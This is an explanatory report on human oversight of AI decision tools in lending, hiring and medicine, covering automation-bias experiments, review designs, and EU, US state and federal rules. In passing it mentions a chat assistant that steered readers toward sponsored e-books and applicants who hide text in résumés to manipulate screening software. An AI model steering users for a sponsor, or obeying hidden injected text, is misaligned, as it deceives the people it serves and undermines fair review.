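A bank may assume that an officer will check the model more carefully if she alone is responsible for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. For each of 10 cases, physicians made a diagnosis, rated their confidence, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change their diagnosis if the advice differed. Three groups read a statement dividing responsibility between physicians and the AI's developers, and received reminders during the task. Under the "dynamic" arrangement, the reminder appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

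| Stated responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Equal responsibility made physicians' confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy, and may have made them less accurate. The dynamic arrangement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), and this remained significant after correcting for the six comparisons between groups.

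It is harder to explain why. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and the groups' first answers were about equally accurate. The reminders would therefore have had to affect which answers physicians changed, not how many. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility makes people less careful, but they didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt. The groups were small, and no physician faced real liability, so the result needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

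The confidence gap of 0.040, across answers that were wrong more than a quarter of the time, presumably compares average confidence with average accuracy. A physician who is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time would have a gap of zero, but she couldn't use her confidence to decide which answers to check.

Giving people responsibility for decisions does little good unless they have time to exercise it. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, found in hospital records that cognitive load changes how emergency physicians divide their attention and mental effort between decisions. A bank that can't hire more officers can have them spend more time on files where their first judgement differs from the model's. An officer with 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If her first judgement agrees with the model on 30 files and she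 spends 8 minutes on each of those, she has 24 minutes for each of the other 10. The drawback is that she spends less time on files where she and the model make the same mistake.

### Second readers and appeals

The effect of a second officer depends on whether one officer or both must object before the bank overrides the model's recommendation. Suppose the model is right on 800 of 1,000 files, and each officer, working independently, rejects 60% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones.

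| Rule for rejecting the model's advice | Errors corrected | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| One officer decides | 120 | 80 | 840 |
| Either of two officers can reject | 168 | 152 | 816 |
| Both officers must reject | 72 | 8 | 864 |

Letting either officer reject the advice catches the most errors but also rejects a lot of good advice. Requiring both to reject it gives the most correct decisions here but lets through 128 of the model's 200 errors. If an uncorrected error costs more than one and a half times as much as a wrong rejection, the bank should let either officer reject the advice. These figures depend on the officers being independent. A second reader who sees the model's advice and the first officer's decision will probably repeat some of their mistakes, so the bank should hide both from her until she has reached her own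 view.

An appeal comes after the decision, and the applicant has to make it. Appeals can uncover wrong refusals, which never appear in repayment records, and they let the baker correct a misread tax return or a false complaint. But she can't see that a man with the same file would have received more, so appeals are a poor defence against bias that shows only across many cases.

Appeals can create a gap between men and women. If 40% of wrongly refused men appeal but only 20% of wrongly refused women do, and half of all appeals succeed, the bank corrects 20 of every 100 wrong refusals for men and 10 for women. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would reach some people who don't appeal. In both appeals and sampled reviews, the new reviewer should start from the evidence, not the recommendation that led to the refusal.

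### Side effects, professionals and time

The experiments differ in whom they tested and in what they reveal about good advice that people rejected.

| Measure | Main effect | Effect on use of right advice | Tested on professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, 2021 | Less over-reliance | Reduced it | No |
| Accuracy figure and coloured lights | Higher scores | Unclear | Yes |
| Warning during the conversation | Less compliance with steering | Unclear | No |
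| Descriptive flags | Choices stayed unbiased | Unclear | Yes |
| Disclosure of limits | Slightly better calibrated trust | Unclear | No |
| Responsibility reminder at disagreement | Higher accuracy | Unclear | Yes |

None of these results establishes that a measure reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. The coloured lights and the responsibility reminder come closest, because both improved professionals' overall performance. But that gain could shrink or reverse where the model is right more often.

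There is even less evidence that the effects last. The trials of lights and reminders used a handful of written cases, and people may stop noticing a signal they see on every file. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* gives a reason for caution, although it concerns prompts in health records rather than AI advice. In a pilot at two clinics, six tools designed to encourage recommended treatment of older adults with diabetes improved adherence by about 5 percentage points, but the full randomised trial found no effect. A bank that introduces coloured lights should therefore keep seeding both right and wrong recommendations for months afterwards, and compare officers who see the lights with those who don't.

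## What law and regulators require

Most of the checks a bank could run on its loan assistant are still voluntary. As of December 2026, the European Union has postponed its main rules on bias testing and human oversight until at least December 2027. Colorado repealed its general AI law before it took effect, and New York City requires audits of hiring tools but enforces the law badly. Older laws on discrimination, data protection and medical malpractice do apply, and malpractice law may discourage doctors from overriding a model.

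### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The lending rules concern the creditworthiness of natural persons, so they would cover the baker if she borrows in her own name, but possibly not if her company borrows.

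The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative techniques (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Monitoring by suppliers after launch (Article 72) | 2 August 2026, with little effect so far |
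| Bias checks, human oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 10, 14 and 26) for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments postponed the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets requirements for them. Article 72 is in a different part, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it is meant to check that high-risk systems still meet the postponed requirements, and it can do very little until those apply.

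Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier that launches a loan assistant in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to banks without meeting the requirements. Suppliers often replace the language model inside a product, which would end the exemption if regulators count it as a significant change.

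### Bias checks and sensitive data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require suppliers ("providers" in the Act) to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It sets no maximum gap between groups. A bank that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a loan assistant can become the provider and take on these duties.

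A bank that only deploys someone else's system has no equivalent duty to test it. However, since July 2026 a new Article 4a has allowed deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, when strictly necessary to detect and correct serious biases. The article states that it doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

To use this exception, the bank must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. It could argue that they wouldn't, because replays of altered files don't cover the officers' final decisions. It must also delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias and keep other parties from accessing it, which could make it hard to use an outside auditor. Gender and age aren't among the specially protected categories in EU data protection law, so the bank doesn't need the exception to compare loans for men and women.

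### Oversight by people who know about automation bias

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

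The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias or reviewing time, although "support" could reasonably include time. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act's uneven division of responsibility in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The supplier has to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bank decides how many files an officer handles and whether her bonus depends on speed.

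Awareness is also a weak standard. Physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still followed planted errors, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a reviewer was unaware of the risk. Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches would be easier, but neither article requires a minimum catch rate. Article 14 is more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate for policing, border control, migration or asylum.

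Training requirements have weakened. The Act originally required companies to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Since July 2026, companies have only had to support staff in developing that understanding, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

EU data protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't assume that having an officer sign every recommendation puts its loans outside these limits.

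### Monitoring duties and a special rule for banks

The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of that data may come from deployers. A supplier that receives only its model's recommendations could detect a change in the model but could not tell how often officers override it. The Commission must publish guidance, with a template for a monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027.

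Deployers will have to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions, report serious incidents and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is being used on them. Under Article 26, banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, so how closely a bank must watch its loan assistant will depend largely on those rules.

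Deployers must generally keep a system's logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a sudden change in recommendations but much too short to compare the recommendations with loan repayments. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

### What the ban on manipulation covers

Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the law firm Reed Smith, formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

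The harm can fall on someone other than the person manipulated. If a supplier designed explanations to make loan officers accept unfair refusals, the ban could apply even though only the applicants suffered. It probably wouldn't apply to the chat assistant that steered readers toward sponsored e-books, because those books were no worse than the others. An applicant who hides text in a résumé also seems to fall outside it, since she is manipulating software and not a person. The ban wouldn't easily cover an explanation that misleads officers by accident.

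### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum passing ratio, and the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

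The law requires tests of the tool's output but not of the recruiter's final choices. Audits that combine data from many jobs can also miss problems, as the pymetrics records showed.

In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one.

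Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city did little proactive enforcement but has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Proactive checks matter because rejected candidates can rarely tell that a tool treated them unfairly, so they have little reason to complain.

### Colorado's retreat and Illinois's new rules

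Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to assess their systems' impact and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 14 May 2026, before these duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement that removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law also drops the impact assessments.

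Colorado's new AI law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). As of December 2026, neither the new law nor the one it replaced is in force.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a company will have 30 days after an unfavorable decision to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person affected will be able to correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that companies must provide this review only where it is commercially reasonable. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such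 technology and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

These rights would help an applicant correct an error in her file. Like a bank's own appeals, they would do little against a bias that can be seen only by comparing many files.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also excludes tools used solely to summarise or present information for human review of administrative processing. A company might therefore try to avoid the law by having its model describe an applicant instead of recommending a decision. Descriptions seem to influence reviewers less than recommendations do, but a one-sided summary could still mislead them.

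National Law Review (2026) reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions.

### Federal law on unequal effects

US federal law imposes no general duty to test AI for bias, but an employer that uses a biased tool can be liable for the results. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group, even unintentionally, which lawyers call disparate impact. If applicants prove such an effect, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if the employer refused to adopt an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

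This gives employers reasons both to test their tools and to avoid testing them. An audit can reveal a problem in time to correct it, but if the employer does nothing, the results may help a rejected applicant prove her case.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Congress wrote disparate impact liability into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue. But they now get less government help with cases that need expensive statistical evidence, much of which the employer holds.

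The principle is less secure in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination against borrowers, including small businesses, but doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the detailed rules, proposed to stop recognising disparate impact under the Act. Borrowers therefore can't count on federal lending rules to protect them from unintended disparities.

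Lenders must also give specific reasons for a refusal, though in some cases only on request. Mistral-7B often gave only "Other" as its reason for refusing mortgages in Hispanic areas, which would not be specific enough.

### Medical software that doctors can check

A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. The exemption might cover a tool that suggests diagnoses from written notes, but it doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as chest X-rays.

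The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses non-binding guidance to explain how it interprets the exemption. In the 2022 version, the FDA discussed automation bias and reasoned that clinicians making urgent decisions may not have time to review a recommendation independently. It took a more permissive position in a January 2026 revision, accepting some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

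The exemption depends on whether clinicians *can* check the software. Software can therefore qualify for lighter regulation even if clinicians don't check it, and Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests that they may not.

### The legal risk of overriding a model

Malpractice law can make it risky for a doctor to reject a model's advice. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this with simulated court cases in a *NEJM AI* study. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether an AI had agreed with the radiologist or flagged the problem.

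Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that mock jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the problem: 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. A smaller share ruled against the radiologist when jurors also learned the AI's error rate.

The error rate matters because the overrides that reach court are very unrepresentative. Suppose a radiologist rejects 1,000 alerts and is right about 990 of them. Those 990 patients have no reason to sue, while each of the other 10 can show a jury that the AI was right. If every wrong override costs her $100,000 in damages and higher insurance, the average cost of an override is $1,000. Ordering another scan costs her nothing, so she has a financial reason to order it even when she is 99% sure the alert is false. Bernstein is concerned about such "defensive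 medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

The study used simulated cases, while real trials have opposing experts and far more evidence, and there are few legal precedents. But the results suggest that a hospital could protect its doctors by recording each system's error rate and the reason for each override. Bettelheim describes further work by Bernstein's team in which double-checking AI results improved prospective jurors' views of whether a doctor had met the duty of care. Many doctors don't have time to double-check, however.

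In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

A full shield might make doctors less careful, although in Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians they were fully responsible didn't detectably improve their accuracy. The disclosure proposal has fewer drawbacks. Error rates would help doctors decide when to override a system and help jurors judge whether a doctor had acted reasonably.

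### Whether the law should require human oversight

Critics argue that oversight duties make flawed systems look acceptable. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

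Defenders of human review answer that a reviewer can be useful without detecting hidden bias, because she can consider evidence the model never received, explain the decision and change it. For example, an applicant who finds a false complaint in her file needs someone with the authority to disregard it. Critics can rightly reply that the bank should be accountable whether or not an officer signs the decision, but a lawsuit years later won't help an applicant who needs the loan this month.

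The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Evidence that reviewers miss bias is a strong argument against relying on them to find it, but a weak argument against letting people appeal to them. The critics' concern is most serious where the law accepts human review in place of testing the model. Article 14 partly avoids this problem because it presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including bias checks. Colorado's new law is more open to this criticism because it keeps human review but drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments.

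Green would instead require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that their proposed form of oversight works. A regulator could similarly ask a bank how many seeded errors its officers catch and how much good advice they reject. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require either figure, so a bank could assign trained officers with full authority to override the model and still not know whether they catch its mistakes.
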